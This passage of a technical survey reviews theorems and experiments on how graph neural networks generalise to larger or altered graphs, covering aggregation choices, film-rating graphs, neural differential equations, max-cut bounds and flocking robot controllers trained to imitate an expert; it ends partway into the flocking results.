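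For example, suppose the task is to report a node's number of neighbours, m, and the trained network computes m − 2·ReLU(m − 60). With up to 60 neighbours, the second term is zero and the answer is right. With 400 neighbours, the network outputs −280. Minimising the training error does little to correct the second term, because the term and its gradient are both zero on practically every training example.

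Yehudai and colleagues prove that failures like this exist for every task in a broad class. They use a node's "d-pattern" to describe what a network with d layers can compute from the node's surroundings. If all nodes start with the same data, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours, and its 2-pattern also records how many neighbours each neighbour has. Two nodes with the same d-pattern always get the same output from a d-layer network. A wide enough network with d + 2 layers can produce any chosen output on each of a finite list of d-patterns. Some choice of weights therefore gives the right answer on every pattern in the small graphs and a wrong answer on the rest.

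For tasks with one answer per graph, the theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible small and large graphs, and that every large graph contains a node whose d-pattern never occurs in the small graphs. Under these conditions, for any task that some d-layer network solves, there is a network with at most d + 3 layers that makes no error on the small graphs and an arbitrarily large error on every large one.

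For tasks with one answer per node, the error on large graphs depends on how common the affected patterns are there. For any set of patterns that covers less than a fraction ε of the nodes in small graphs, there is a network that errs only on that set, so its error on large graphs is the set's share of the nodes there. In the random graphs above, a network could be wrong at exactly the nodes with 49 or more neighbours. It would err at about 3.5% of nodes in graphs of 100 nodes, 17% in graphs of 110 and all of them in graphs of 1,000.

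Robots at constant density are much less exposed to unseen neighbourhoods. If they stand at random with six neighbours on average, about 0.14% of them have 15 or more. A team of 100 usually has no such robot, and a team of 10,000 has about 14. If the network failed only on those robots, the average error would barely change, but the failures would matter a lot if one robot's mistake could block a corridor.

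The theorem shows that bad weights exist, but training might still find good ones. Any model flexible enough to treat each pattern separately has weights that fit the training data perfectly but give wrong answers on other graphs, so their existence is weak evidence of failure in practice. The theorem is more worrying because a separate proof shows, for edge counting, that training does reach such weights when the training graphs are too similar. Yehudai and colleagues also measured larger errors on larger graphs when the number of neighbours grew with graph size.

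By the same argument, a d-layer network that is exactly right at every node of the small graphs is also right at every node of the large ones, provided that every d-pattern in the large graphs also occurs in the small ones and that the right answer depends only on the pattern.

In *On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs*, Pluska and Malhotra (2025) ask when the error measured on one large random graph can be trusted. Suppose the graph is, with equal probability, either one big ring or a set of nodes without edges, and the task is to predict whether each node is isolated. A network that always predicts "not isolated" has an error of 0 on the ring and 1 on the graph without edges. Its expected error is one half, but the error measured on a single graph is never close to that, however large the graph is.

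They prove that, for message-passing networks with k layers, the measured error converges to the expected error for every network exactly when the share of nodes with each k-step pattern settles to a fixed value as the graph grows. With two or more layers, this condition requires sparse graphs, in which the number of edges is at most proportional to the number of nodes. Dense random graphs don't meet it. For each size n, some network correctly outputs whether a node has an odd or even number of neighbours when that number is below n, and gives the opposite answer above n. On dense random graphs, that network is right at every node when the graph has n nodes, but wrong at almost every node when the graph is much larger.

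This doesn't contradict the graphon theorem, which gives transfer only on dense graphs, because the two results cover different networks. Pluska and Malhotra allow any function of the neighbours' data, including one that flips its answer with every extra neighbour. The graphon theorem limits the slope of the frequency response and divides S by n, so adding one neighbour to 400 hardly changes the output. Any useful guarantee on dense graphs seems to need some limit of that kind.

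### Sum, mean and maximum

How a network combines messages from a node's neighbours largely determines how it behaves as neighbourhoods grow. Suppose each neighbour holds a random number between 0 and 1. With 40 neighbours, the sum is about 20, the mean about 0.5 and the maximum about 0.98. With 400 neighbours, the sum is about 200, the mean still about 0.5 and the maximum about 0.998. If the network was trained on the smaller neighbourhoods, the mean and the maximum still give the next layer inputs close to those it saw in training, but the sum does not.

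However, the mean and the maximum discard information. If every neighbour holds the value 1, a node with three neighbours and a node with 300 get the same mean and the same maximum, so a robot cannot tell from either one that it is in a crowd.

Levin and colleagues give a general theory of such choices. It starts by deciding when a small input and a large one count as the same thing. One option is to treat a set as equivalent to the set with every element doubled. Another is to treat it as equivalent to the set with extra zeros added. The three operations respond differently, as the set (−3, −1) shows:

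| Operation | Original set | Every element doubled | Two zeros added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| Mean | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Maximum | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Adding zeros to the inputs doesn't change their sum, and duplicating every input doesn't change their mean or maximum. The right choice depends on the task. For example, doubling a team should double its total power use but leave its average speed the same.

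A model must also give similar outputs on similar inputs, with the same constant bounding the change in output relative to the change in input at every size. Changing one element out of 1,000 makes little difference on average but can change the maximum a lot, so the maximum meets this condition only if we measure the difference between sets by their worst-matched element. On samples from a standard normal distribution, which has no upper limit, the expected maximum keeps growing, from about 2.2 for 40 numbers to 3.0 for 400. In the test on untrained networks, the outputs of the network that used the maximum diverged, as did those of the summing network.

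Levin and colleagues prove that a network meeting both conditions transfers across sizes, meaning that its outputs on two samples of the same limit approach each other as both samples grow. Their experiments on sets support matching the operation to the task. A network that used the mean did best at estimating a statistic of the distribution a sample came from, and one that used the maximum was well suited to finding the largest distance from the origin. But meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee good performance. On a task that involved weighing triangles in a graph, a message-passing network that provably transfers did badly because it can't detect triangles.

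The theory also gives a bound on size generalisation, which limits the gap between the average error on N training examples of size n and the expected error on the infinite limit. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, at the rate at which samples approach the limit. The rest shrinks as N grows, sometimes very slowly. If the inputs vary along five independent directions and the output is a single number, the slowest term falls like N^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many examples.

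For graphs, Levin and colleagues use doubling, which replaces each node with two copies. This describes a team that gets denser on the same ground, but not one that spreads out, where the larger graph has more neighbourhoods of the same kind.

For such a team the plain sum may be safe. Nerem and colleagues prove that if the number of neighbours has a fixed upper limit, the sensitivity of a network with plain sums to its starting data doesn't depend on graph size. Robots that can't overlap have such a limit, since only so many fit within radio range, but in a dense crowd it may be far higher than any neighbour count in the training data.

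### Theorems for graphs with few edges

*Convergence and Stability of Graph Convolutional Networks on Large Random Graphs* (Keriven, Bietti and Vaiter, 2020) covers graphs of intermediate density. Its model places n nodes at random points and joins nodes at u and v with probability αₙW(u, v), where the factor αₙ makes the graph sparser as n grows. The theorem needs αₙ to be at least some constant times (log n)/n, so the number of neighbours can grow as slowly as log n, for example from 23 at 100 nodes to 46 at 10,000.

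The network divides each edge's weight by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of neighbours at its two ends. This adjusts for density, so a robot needs to know only how many neighbours it has and how many each of them has, not the size of the team.

With high probability, the root mean square gap between the network's outputs and those of its continuous limit is at most

C₁/√n + C₂/√(nαₙ),

where C₁ depends weakly on the desired probability. There is no remainder from small eigenvalues. However, nαₙ is roughly the number of neighbours, so the second term shrinks extremely slowly. Going from 23 neighbours to 46 reduces it by only 29%, and this takes 100 times as many nodes. Halving it takes four times as many neighbours, which in this example means 100 million nodes. If the number of neighbours stays constant, the term doesn't shrink at all, and Keriven and colleagues describe many questions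 about that case as open.

This theorem allows W to have jumps, so W can be 1 for points within a fixed distance and 0 beyond, much like links between robots with fixed-range radios. But the model doesn't match how those links behave as the team grows. As robots are added to the same area, the model leaves out a growing share of the possible links at random, whereas a real robot usually has links to nearly every robot close by.

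Le and Jegelka handle sparse limits by comparing how two graphs transform data. For data x on a graph, they record the pair (xᵢ, (Sx)ᵢ) at every node. These pairs form a cloud of points in the plane, and clouds can be compared even when the graphs have different sizes. On a ring of any length, data that varies slowly from node to node gives pairs close to the line y = 2x. Two graphs are close if every cloud from either one is near some cloud from the other. The full definition does this for several lists of data at once.

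They prove that the distance between a network on a graph with n nodes and the same network on the infinite limit shrinks like 1/√n. This bound also has no remainder, but the graphon theorem's main error on a fixed grid shrinks faster, like 1/n. The constants are large. For a two-layer network on a ring, with 64 features and the matrices S and S², the main term for slowly varying data is P·384/√n, where the constant P depends on the depth and the filter length. Since the distance can never exceed 1, if P is about 1 the bound gives no information for graphs with fewer than roughly 147,000 nodes.

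A more serious restriction is that the infinite graph must turn data that is constant on equal blocks of nodes into data that is also constant on those blocks, or turn smooth data into smooth data. Le and Jegelka call this their most restrictive assumption. They verify it for infinite rows, two- and three-dimensional grids, hypercubes and smooth graphons. The graphons are dense, and the other graphs are very regular. For a team of robots at irregular positions, the neighbourhood argument still seems the better guide, though it gives no usable number.

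### Learning an algorithm from small graphs

The positive results so far compare outputs or assume that training has already gone well. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) prove the stronger result that, for certain algorithms, a small enough training loss on a finite set of graphs guarantees a small error on graphs of every size.

The proof needs a notion of distance between inputs, where an input is a graph with a chosen node. For any radius r, a finite set of inputs must come within r of every possible input, including those on arbitrarily large graphs. Training uses that finite set. Both the network f and the target f* must change by at most a fixed constant times the distance, and a penalty in the loss keeps the network's constant from exceeding the target's. For any input x, let y be the nearest training input. Then

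|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| + |f(y) − f*(y)| + |f*(y) − f*(x)|.

If both constants are 1, r is 0.01 and the network has an error of at most 0.01 on every training input, its error is at most 0.03 everywhere. The loss is an average, so with 10,000 training inputs the average error must be at most one millionth to guarantee that no single error exceeds 0.01.

Wittig and colleagues prove that networks with a mean, a maximum, a minimum or a suitably normalised sum satisfy the conditions. Networks with plain sums don't if the number of neighbours is unlimited. A plain sum can count neighbours, and this count differs for every size of complete graph, in which every pair of nodes has an edge. Any distance between graphs that is compatible with the count must therefore keep all complete graphs at least a fixed distance apart, so no finite set of graphs comes close to all of them.

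Their best example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. The source node starts with 0 and every other node with a very large number. In each step, every node adds each neighbour's number to the length of the edge between them, then keeps the smallest of these sums and its own number. After K steps, each node has the length of the shortest path from the source that uses at most K edges.

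A network with K layers that takes a minimum in each can reproduce this exactly. Wittig and colleagues construct K + 1 training graphs, all simple paths, and add to the loss a weighted penalty on the absolute values of the network's parameters. If the loss is within ε < ½ of its lowest possible value, then on any graph the network's error on a K-step distance x is at most ε(x + 1). For ε = 0.1 and a distance of 20, the error is at most 2.1.

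No node in the training paths has more than two neighbours, yet the guarantee covers a node with 500. This is consistent with the theorem of Yehudai and colleagues, whose bad fits are for networks that use plain sums and have no penalty. Here the network takes a minimum, and the minimum of 500 numbers is still one of those numbers. The penalty also excludes the bad fits. An ordinary penalty, which favours small weights, isn't always enough, because Yehudai and colleagues show that for edge counting the correct weights are generally not the smallest ones that fit.

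The "any graph" result covers only a fixed number of steps, K. A three-layer network on a row of 1,000 nodes gives good three-step answers, but nodes more than three edges from the source still hold a very large number. The penalty's strength and the edge lengths in the training paths both grow exponentially with K, which makes long paths impractical to train on. The theorem also assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent may not achieve.

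Another of the paper's examples, PageRank, is less informative than it looks. PageRank scores a web page by the scores of the pages that link to it. The paper's version starts every score at 1 and repeatedly mixes a constant with the average of the neighbours' scores, so every score stays at 1. The usual version divides each neighbour's score by that neighbour's own number of links, which a plain mean can't do.

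Standard message-passing networks cannot learn some algorithms, however they are trained. If nothing marks the source node, then on a ring with equal edge weights every node gets the same output, although the distances from the source differ. Wittig and colleagues prove that no standard network can approximate shortest paths from an unmarked source or the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. More expressive designs that mark nodes one at a time can do both.

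In their tests with a marked source, networks that had learned two or three steps of Bellman–Ford did no worse on random graphs of 1,024 nodes than on graphs of 64, even when the number of neighbours per node grew with the graph.

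## Controlled experiments on altered and enlarged graphs

The theorems bound how much a trained network's output can differ between two graphs, but most of the bounds are too loose to predict the actual difference, so researchers measure it in experiments. They train a network, freeze its weights and run it on graphs that differ from the training graph in a known way, with stronger edges, more nodes or bigger hubs. The graphs stay fixed while the network runs, so these tests leave out the feedback that moving robots add.

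### Altering the edges of a film graph

Gama and colleagues tested their stability theorem on film ratings from the public MovieLens collection, in which 943 users rated some of 1,582 films. Each film is a node, and edges join it to the ten films whose ratings correlate most strongly with its own. For each user, a node's value is that user's rating of the film, from 1 to 5, or 0 if the user didn't rate it. The network predicts the user's rating of *Star Wars*, which 583 of the users had rated. The researchers replaced that rating with 0 in the input and used the original rating as the correct answer.

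They trained three models, each with 64 filters of five weights:

- a bank of linear graph filters
- a GCNN layer with ReLU
- the same GCNN layer, restricted to integral Lipschitz filters, whose response is nearly flat at large eigenvalues

The root mean square errors on unseen users were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83, averaged over five random splits of the data. The errors varied by about 0.15 between splits because each test set had only about 58 users. Within the precision of this test, the three models are equally accurate on the original graph. This makes the comparison fair, because greater stability didn't come with visibly worse predictions.

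In the first test, the researchers strengthened the edges by random amounts that meet the strict condition for the bound 2Cε, so at small ε every edge grows by nearly the same proportion. With ε = 0.1, edges grow by 18% to 20%. With ε = 1, the largest value tested, some edges barely change and others nearly triple. The rating errors of all three models hardly changed at small ε. At larger ε, the error of the integral Lipschitz model changed least.

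This test isolates the effect of the filters' slope, but it changes the graph only mildly, since no edge weakens, appears or disappears.

The second test is more realistic because film similarities are only estimates, which get worse with fewer ratings. The models trained on a graph built from 90% of the available training data and then ran on graphs built from smaller shares, down to 10%. The output of the integral Lipschitz layer changed about a tenth as much as that of the unrestricted GCNN layer, which changed slightly less than that of the linear filters. ReLU may explain this last difference, since it can shrink the gap between two values but never widen it. The bounds were loose, as in the first test.

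The factor of ten applies to the layer's 64 output features, not to the predicted rating. Gama and colleagues did report changes in the rating error for the first test, but there the models differed little until the edges had changed a lot. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the integral Lipschitz constant matters for stability, but weaker evidence that someone using the recommendations would notice a difference.

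### Adding films to the graph

Ruiz and colleagues ran a similar test on graph size, using a larger MovieLens collection with a million ratings. They kept the 3,416 films with at least five ratings. They trained a bank of graph filters and a one-layer GCNN, each with 64 features and five weights per filter, again to predict a user's rating of *Star Wars*. They trained the models on graphs of 500, 750, 1,000 and so on up to 2,000 films, then ran them on all 3,416.

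A user's opinion of *Star Wars* doesn't depend on how many other films are in the graph, so the right answer is the same at both graph sizes, unlike in the earlier example of counting neighbours.

For both models, the gap between the error on the training graph and the error on the full graph shrank as the training graph grew. The graphon theorem predicts this, but almost any theory would. A model trained on all 3,416 films would have no gap, since the two graphs would be identical, and 2,000 films is more than half of the total. A target graph many times larger than every training graph would have been a harder test.

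The GCNN transferred better than the linear filters at most sizes, but only very slightly. Ruiz and colleagues suspected that it had learned filters with steep frequency responses, so they retrained it with a penalty on the largest slope. The penalised GCNN had a smaller gap than both other models, which supports the theorem's conclusion that filters with gentler frequency responses transfer better.

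To judge a penalty, we need to know the error itself as well as the gap. A filter that keeps only the weight h₀ ignores the graph, so it makes identical predictions with 500 films and with 3,416. But the input at *Star Wars* is always 0, so this filter would predict the same rating for every user. When trained on the full graph, the filter bank and the unpenalised GCNN both reached an error of 0.81, which a transferred model has to approach.

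Transfer can save a lot of computation. If every pair of films has an edge, a pass over 500 films takes about 2% as much computation as a pass over 3,416.

### More nodes with similar neighbourhoods

Film graphs come in one version, so it's hard to vary one property at a time. In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) instead generate families of random graphs. They start with a fixed list of communities, each with its own typical data, typical number of neighbours and tendency to link to each of the others. For each new graph, they pick some of these communities and draw the nodes and edges at random. What a network learns about a community on one graph therefore remains true on other graphs that include it.

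Networks trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes were tested on graphs of 250 to 400 nodes and of 550 to 700 nodes. When the task was to identify each node's community, accuracy fell by only about 2%.

The neighbourhood argument for sparse graphs predicts a result like this. In a graph of n nodes, the generator sets the probability of an edge to about d/(n − 1), where d is the average number of neighbours. If d stays in the same range, a node in a graph of 600 nodes has about as many neighbours as a node in a graph of 100, and their data look much the same. GPS, which adds attention between distant nodes to message passing, and neural sheaf diffusion, which also has less local components, lost a little more accuracy than the local networks.

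### Hubs that grow with the graph

Keeping the average number of neighbours fixed doesn't guarantee that neighbourhoods stay the same, because a few nodes may gain a great many neighbours. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* looks at this case in detail. A neural ordinary differential equation is a model in which neural networks compute how fast each node's state is changing, and a numerical solver uses these rates to step forward in time. Here the rate of change at node i is

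f(xᵢ) + g(xᵢ) · Σ h(xⱼ), with the sum running over the neighbours j of node i.

The functions f, g and h are three small neural networks with 25,542 weights in total. The training data come from five known systems of exactly this form: the spread of an infection, chemical reactions, gene regulation, population growth and the activity of brain regions. The researchers regard this as a best case because the model has the same structure as the system it imitates, so a failure on large graphs would not be due to the model's structure.

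Each model was trained on a single 64-node graph with 256 random starting states, then run on 100 new graphs at each size up to 8,192 nodes. All the graphs had ten neighbours per node on average, but a setting in the random graph model controls how unequal the neighbour counts are. With the weakest hubs, the best-connected node has roughly 27 neighbours at 64 nodes and 150 at 8,192. With the strongest hubs, it has about 40 at 64 nodes and a thousand or more at 8,192.

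| Hubs | Infection | Chemical reactions | Genes, populations, brain regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Error flat or slowly rising | Error flat or slowly rising | Error flat or slowly rising |
| Moderate | Transfers well | Transfers well | Error rises substantially |
| Strong | Error stays low | Error rises | Error rises |

The researchers explain most of the table by working out each system's steady state, where nothing changes any more. In the infection model, a node's state is at most 1 however many neighbours it has. If the neighbours' average state is 0.9, the steady state is about 0.92 for a node with ten neighbours and 0.999 for one with 1,000. In the brain model, the steady state is roughly a quarter of the number of neighbours, or about 2.6 with ten neighbours and 250 with 1,000. In the gene and population models, it grows more slowly, like the square root of the number of neighbours.

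A network trained on states up to about 10 has not learned how to handle a state of 250. The problem also spreads to the hub's neighbours, because they add h(250) to their own sums.

This doesn't explain the result for chemical reactions, where the error still rises when hubs are strong even though a hub's state shrinks towards zero. One possible cause is that the model sums over neighbours, so small errors in h add up. If h is 0.01 too large for every neighbour, the sum is off by 0.1 at a node with ten neighbours and by 10 at a node with 1,000. In the infection model, the factor g(x) = 1 − x reduces such an error because it shrinks towards zero as a node's state approaches 1.

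In the same study, every model eventually settled into a steady state that was stable under small disturbances, on graphs of up to 4,096 nodes. On graphs with strong hubs, however, that state moved further from the true one as the graph grew, so stability on a large graph doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

Missing nodes also increased prediction error. The researchers hid some of the nodes in the 8,192-node graphs, gave the model the rest, and compared its predictions with the true behaviour of the full system. In the infection model, the error started to rise when only ten nodes were missing. The effect looks large partly because the error on the complete graph was so low. For some of the other models, the error stayed level until about 100 nodes were missing, and the worst performers had little accuracy to lose. On graphs with strong hubs, random removal did less harm in several systems,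 possibly because it rarely removes a hub.

### One answer for a whole graph

Van Langendonck and colleagues also trained networks to count the triangles in a graph, using the same sizes as in the community test. Only GPS, neural sheaf diffusion and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the data from each node's neighbours, learned the task. GPS and neural sheaf diffusion stayed accurate on larger graphs, but GIN failed. Neural sheaf diffusion ran out of memory on the largest graphs.

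GIN may fail because, like other standard message-passing networks, it can't detect triangles directly and has to estimate their number from related quantities, such as how many neighbours each node has. In a simple random graph with d neighbours per node, the expected number of triangles is about d³/6, whatever the number of nodes. With d = 6, that is about 36 triangles at both 100 and 600 nodes. But GIN usually adds up a contribution from every node, which makes the total about six times larger at 600 nodes than at 100. Training on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes can find weights that roughly correct for this, but the correction need not hold outside that range.

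Van Langendonck and colleagues divide the error in the count by the average number of nodes, so miscounting by ten triangles adds much less to the measured error on a large graph than on a small one. GIN got worse despite this advantage, which makes its failure look more serious. For the same reason, the steady scores of the other two designs are slightly less impressive than they look.

In *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how error grows with graph size on the maximum-cut problem. This problem is to split a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Exact solvers repeatedly need an upper bound on the best cut, which they get from an easier version of the problem, the semidefinite relaxation. The relaxation gives each node a vector of length one instead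 of assigning it to one of two groups. Chen and colleagues trained a network to approximate the solution of the relaxation.

The network was trained on random graphs of 100 nodes with an edge probability of 0.1, then tested on larger graphs with the same probability. The gap is the difference between the network's value and the exact value for the relaxation, as a percentage of the exact value. The ± figures show the spread over three training runs.

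| Nodes | Average neighbours | Gap, main design | Gap, sparser design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.598 ± 0.005 | 0.628 ± 0.004 |
| 150 | 15 | 2.545 ± 0.476 | 3.201 ± 0.547 |
| 200 | 20 | 4.089 ± 0.453 | 4.712 ± 0.466 |

A 4% gap matters a lot for this purpose. By a standard estimate for random graphs, the exact bound is roughly 400 edges at 100 nodes, the training size, and 1,450 at 200. The network's bound is therefore off by two or three edges at 100 nodes and by about 60 at 200. A solver can discard a branch of its search only if the upper bound is less than one edge above the best cut it has found, so a bound that is 60 edges too high would rarely let it discard anything.

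The experiment can't separate the effect of graph size from the effect of having more neighbours per node. Because the edge probability stays at 0.1, doubling the number of nodes also doubles the average number of neighbours. Both designs sum messages, and the main one sums over every node in the graph. A test at 200 nodes with an edge probability of 0.05 would have kept the average number of neighbours at ten.

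The main design's three training runs differ in accuracy by about 0.005 percentage points at 100 nodes and by nearly half a point at 150 nodes. So training finds different sets of weights that are equally good on the training distribution, but some transfer better than others. Accuracy at the training size does not show which ones will transfer better.

Results were better when graphs got smaller. Chen and colleagues built the network into an exact solver and trained it on graphs from the 100-node family and on smaller graphs made by merging nodes. With an edge probability of 0.5, the network's bounds were tight enough to discard 85.5% of the branches that exact bounds would have discarded on 60-node graphs, 86.8% on 80-node graphs and 83.8% on 100-node graphs. The test is milder than it looks because merging nodes had already produced training graphs of those sizes, although they were denser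 and had different edge weights.

Neural networks can transfer to new graphs even when the answer depends on the whole graph. In *Going with the Flow*, Kempinski and Kachman (2025) study networks of pipes or cables in which different players own the edges. They measure each player's influence by its Banzhaf value, the average extra flow from source to sink that the player adds when it joins a random group of the others. The number of steps needed to compute this exactly doubles with each extra player. They generated 200,000 random graphs for each combination of size (20, 50 or 100 nodes), number of players (5, 10 or 20) and edge probability (0.5 to 1). They tested the neural networks on combinations left out of training and report strong generalisation to new sizes and structures.

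Two features of the task probably help. Kempinski and Kachman scale the influence values of each graph to add up to 1, so the correct values don't grow with the number of nodes. The graphs are also dense, with at least half of all possible edges present, so the bottleneck is usually at the source or the sink, where all the flow has to pass through one node's edges. The answer then depends mostly on who owns the edges at those two nodes, which makes the task almost local.

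Changing the number of players is different from changing the number of nodes because the input has a separate slot for each player. The researchers fill unused slots with zeros. If a network trains with five players, the input weights for the other slots only multiply zeros, so they can't be learned from the training examples. Going from 20 players to 5 should therefore be much easier than going from 5 to 20.

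### Changing the mix of nodes and edges

A trained network may also be applied to graphs of the same size but with a different structure. Van Langendonck and colleagues tested this by shifting either the average number of neighbours by 4 or the share of edges that join nodes of the same community by 0.1. The same shift could help or harm depending on the training graphs. Raising the share of edges within communities hurt some networks trained on graphs where this share was low, but improved results for a network trained on a medium share. GIN was very sensitive to changes in the number of neighbours when trained on graphs with few edges, as expected, because it sums over neighbours.

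The researchers trained the neural differential equations on graphs with moderate hubs and moderate clustering, which is the tendency of a node's neighbours to be neighbours of each other. On other graphs of 64 nodes, the error stayed the same or fell when hubs and clustering were weaker, and rose when they were stronger. A graph with hubs also contains many nodes with few neighbours, so training on it also covers the kind of node found in graphs without hubs. At 8,192 nodes, the infection model still did well unless hubs were stronger than in training, while the error of the other four models rose at every setting. Clustering made little difference at that size.

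These results suggest that researchers should test on new graphs even if they don't plan to change the graph size. Many standard comparisons train and test on different nodes of one graph. Van Langendonck and colleagues found that the designs ranked differently when tested on unseen graphs instead. GIN was among the best on a single graph and poor on new ones, while neural sheaf diffusion did the opposite. The researchers suggest that GIN had memorised the structure of the single graph.

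Comparisons on synthetic graphs could also be misleading. To check this, they took five real collections of graphs, generated synthetic families with matching properties, and ranked the designs on both. The two rankings correlated positively for all five collections. This supports using the synthetic families to compare designs, but it doesn't show that a 2% loss on synthetic graphs would mean a 2% loss on real ones.

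### Task, neighbourhood and aggregation

The size tests differ mainly in whether the network gives an answer for each node or for the whole graph, how the number of neighbours per node changes, and how the network combines messages. The table includes the shortest-path networks of Wittig and colleagues, which learned two or three steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm.

| Task | Answer for | Neighbours as the graph grows | Messages combined by | Result on larger graphs |
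|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding communities | Each node | About the same | Various | About 2% less accurate |
| Dynamics, weak hubs | Each node | Same average, hubs up to about 150 | Sum | Little or no loss |
| Dynamics, strong hubs | Each node | Same average, hubs of 1,000 or more | Sum | Large loss in four of five systems |
| Shortest paths, 64 to 1,024 nodes | Each node | Same or growing | Minimum | No loss |
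| Counting triangles (GIN) | Whole graph | About the same | Sum | Fails |
| Bound on the maximum cut | Whole graph | Grow with size | Sum | Gap grows from 0.6% to 4.1% |

Predictions for each node transfer well to a larger graph as long as its nodes have numbers of neighbours that also occur in training. When nodes have many more neighbours than in training, sum aggregation usually fails. The infection model is an exception because its dynamics keep the states below 1. Minimum aggregation avoids the problem in the shortest-path task, but only because the correct answer there is a minimum.

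Whole-graph answers generally did worse, but the evidence doesn't show that they are inherently harder. Both failures in the table combine a whole-graph answer with a sum, so either could be responsible. The Banzhaf test, whose answers have a fixed scale, suggests that the main problem is the scale of the sums and the answers. Settling this would require running the same task with a sum and with a mean, and changing the number of nodes while keeping the neighbourhoods fixed.

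The results in the table are fairly encouraging for robot teams in which each robot chooses its own action and the density stays the same as the team grows. They are much less encouraging for teams that become denser as they grow, or in which a single base station communicates with every robot.

### Trials of remedies

Penalising steep filters is the remedy with the most direct support. In one film test, it made a GCNN less sensitive to altered edges without measurably reducing its accuracy on the original graph. In the other, it improved the network's transfer to more films. But both tests used the same type of task, a single layer and a prediction at a single node. Accuracy may have held up in the first test because the task did not need steep filters.

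Wittig and colleagues instead penalise the sensitivity of the whole network, using an upper limit B on that sensitivity. For an ordinary feedforward network, B is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, so two layers with norms 2 and 3 give B = 6. The penalty is zero until B exceeds the corresponding limit for the target algorithm, and then grows in proportion to the excess. If the target's limit is 4 and the penalty strength is 0.1, this network's penalty is 0.2. An earlier guarantee for Bellman–Ford relied on a non-differentiable penalty, which is hard to train with gradient descent.

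The method works well when the target is a known algorithm, because we can calculate the target's sensitivity and generate correct answers for any graph. It's much harder to use for a robot controller, because nobody knows how quickly the best action should change with the robot's surroundings.

Two more global alternatives, GPS and neural sheaf diffusion, kept counting triangles correctly on larger graphs but lost a little accuracy on communities. Neural sheaf diffusion also needed too much memory at 550 to 700 nodes. In a robot team, attention between distant robots would require them to communicate over long distances, which a local controller is meant to avoid.

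Chen and colleagues limit the damage from poor transfer instead of preventing it. Their network's raw output may not be a valid upper bound, so they add a correction based on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from that output. The corrected value is a valid bound at any graph size. If a graph is too large for the network, the solver takes longer but still finds the best cut. On graphs of 60 to 100 nodes, the solver with corrected bounds was 5.6 to 10.6 times faster than the same solver with exact bounds. Few control problems allow a bad answer to be corrected with so little computation.

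None of these experiments tests whether including large hubs in the training data helps a network handle growing hubs, though this seems the most obvious thing to try. It would lose some of the savings from training on small graphs, since a hub with 1,000 neighbours needs a graph of at least 1,001 nodes.

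## Simulated robot teams trained to imitate an expert

In simulated robot teams, unlike in the experiments on fixed graphs, each output moves an agent and so changes which agents can communicate next. These simulations test whether a trained network still works under this feedback, including when the team grows.

### Copying an expert that sees the whole team

The most common test is flocking. Agents start with random velocities and have to reach a common velocity without colliding. If every agent knew the velocity of every other agent, this would be easy. The usual expert gives agent i the acceleration

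uᵢ = −Σ(vᵢ − vⱼ) − (collision term),

with the sum running over all N agents. The sum equals N times the gap between the agent's velocity and the team's average. The collision term pushes agents apart when they come too close.

Getting every agent's velocity to every other agent at once is hard. If each agent instead applies the formula only to the agents within radio range, the flock can break up. *Learning Decentralized Swarms Using Rotation Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Transue and Wang, 2025) shows a simulated flock whose communication graph is disconnected from the 27th time step onward under this rule. From the same start, a trained network that also uses information from more distant agents keeps the flock connected.

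That network comes from Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks*. They simulate flights controlled by the expert and record, for each agent at each moment, the information it could have received from its neighbours and the action the expert chose for it. They then train a graph neural network to predict the action from the information. The expert is not needed after training.

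Transfer to larger teams is most valuable when the expert is too slow to run on them. This happens in path planning, where each agent must cross a map to its own goal without collisions. Finding the best joint plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large team. The flocking expert is fast enough for large teams because it only adds up N terms per agent, and Tolstaya and colleagues used 100 agents as their baseline. The flocking results therefore demonstrate transfer on an easy case.

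A network trained only on the expert's flights is trained only on situations the expert gets into, so a mistake in use may lead it to an unfamiliar situation, where it may make a worse mistake. The standard remedy, dataset aggregation, lets the partly trained network steer, records what the expert would have done in the resulting situations, and adds those answers to the training data. Gama and colleagues do this for path planning, adding 500 new runs at each validation step. For flocking, they use 400 expert flights of two seconds each.

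### Messages that arrive late

Information from distant agents has to travel through the agents in between, and each hop takes one time step. The filter therefore applies the last k matrices S to data that is k steps old, which matches the assumption in the equivariance proof for moving robots.

For example, suppose three agents hold the values (1, 2, 4) at time 0. At time 1 only agents 2 and 3 are in range of each other, and at time 2 only agents 1 and 2 are. Agent 2 receives the 4 from agent 3 at time 1 and passes it to agent 1 at time 2. The number is then two steps old, and it has reached agent 1 although no path joined agents 1 and 3 at any single moment. In matrix form, S(2)S(1)x(0) = (4, 0, 0).

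Agents forward sums of the information they receive instead of listing each agent's information separately, so message length doesn't depend on team size. Forwarding causes a delay, but it is small in these simulations. Each time step lasts 0.01 seconds, so information from three hops away is 0.03 seconds old. An agent moving at 3 m/s travels 9 cm in that time, a short distance compared with the 2-metre radio range.

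Each agent's input is three sums over its neighbours, each with two components. One adds up the differences in velocity, and the other two add up relative positions, weighted so that close neighbours count for more. Tolstaya and colleagues chose these sums because the neighbours-only version of the expert's formula is a weighted combination of them. The network can therefore represent that rule easily, and it has to learn what to add to it using information from more distant agents.

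### Flocking with up to 100 agents

Gama and colleagues trained their networks on teams of 50 agents and tested them, with the weights unchanged, on teams of up to 100. The costs below come from the first version of the experiment, in their short 2020 paper. The cost is the average squared gap between an agent's velocity and the team's mean, summed over the 200 time steps of a flight. The ± figures show the spread over five data sets.

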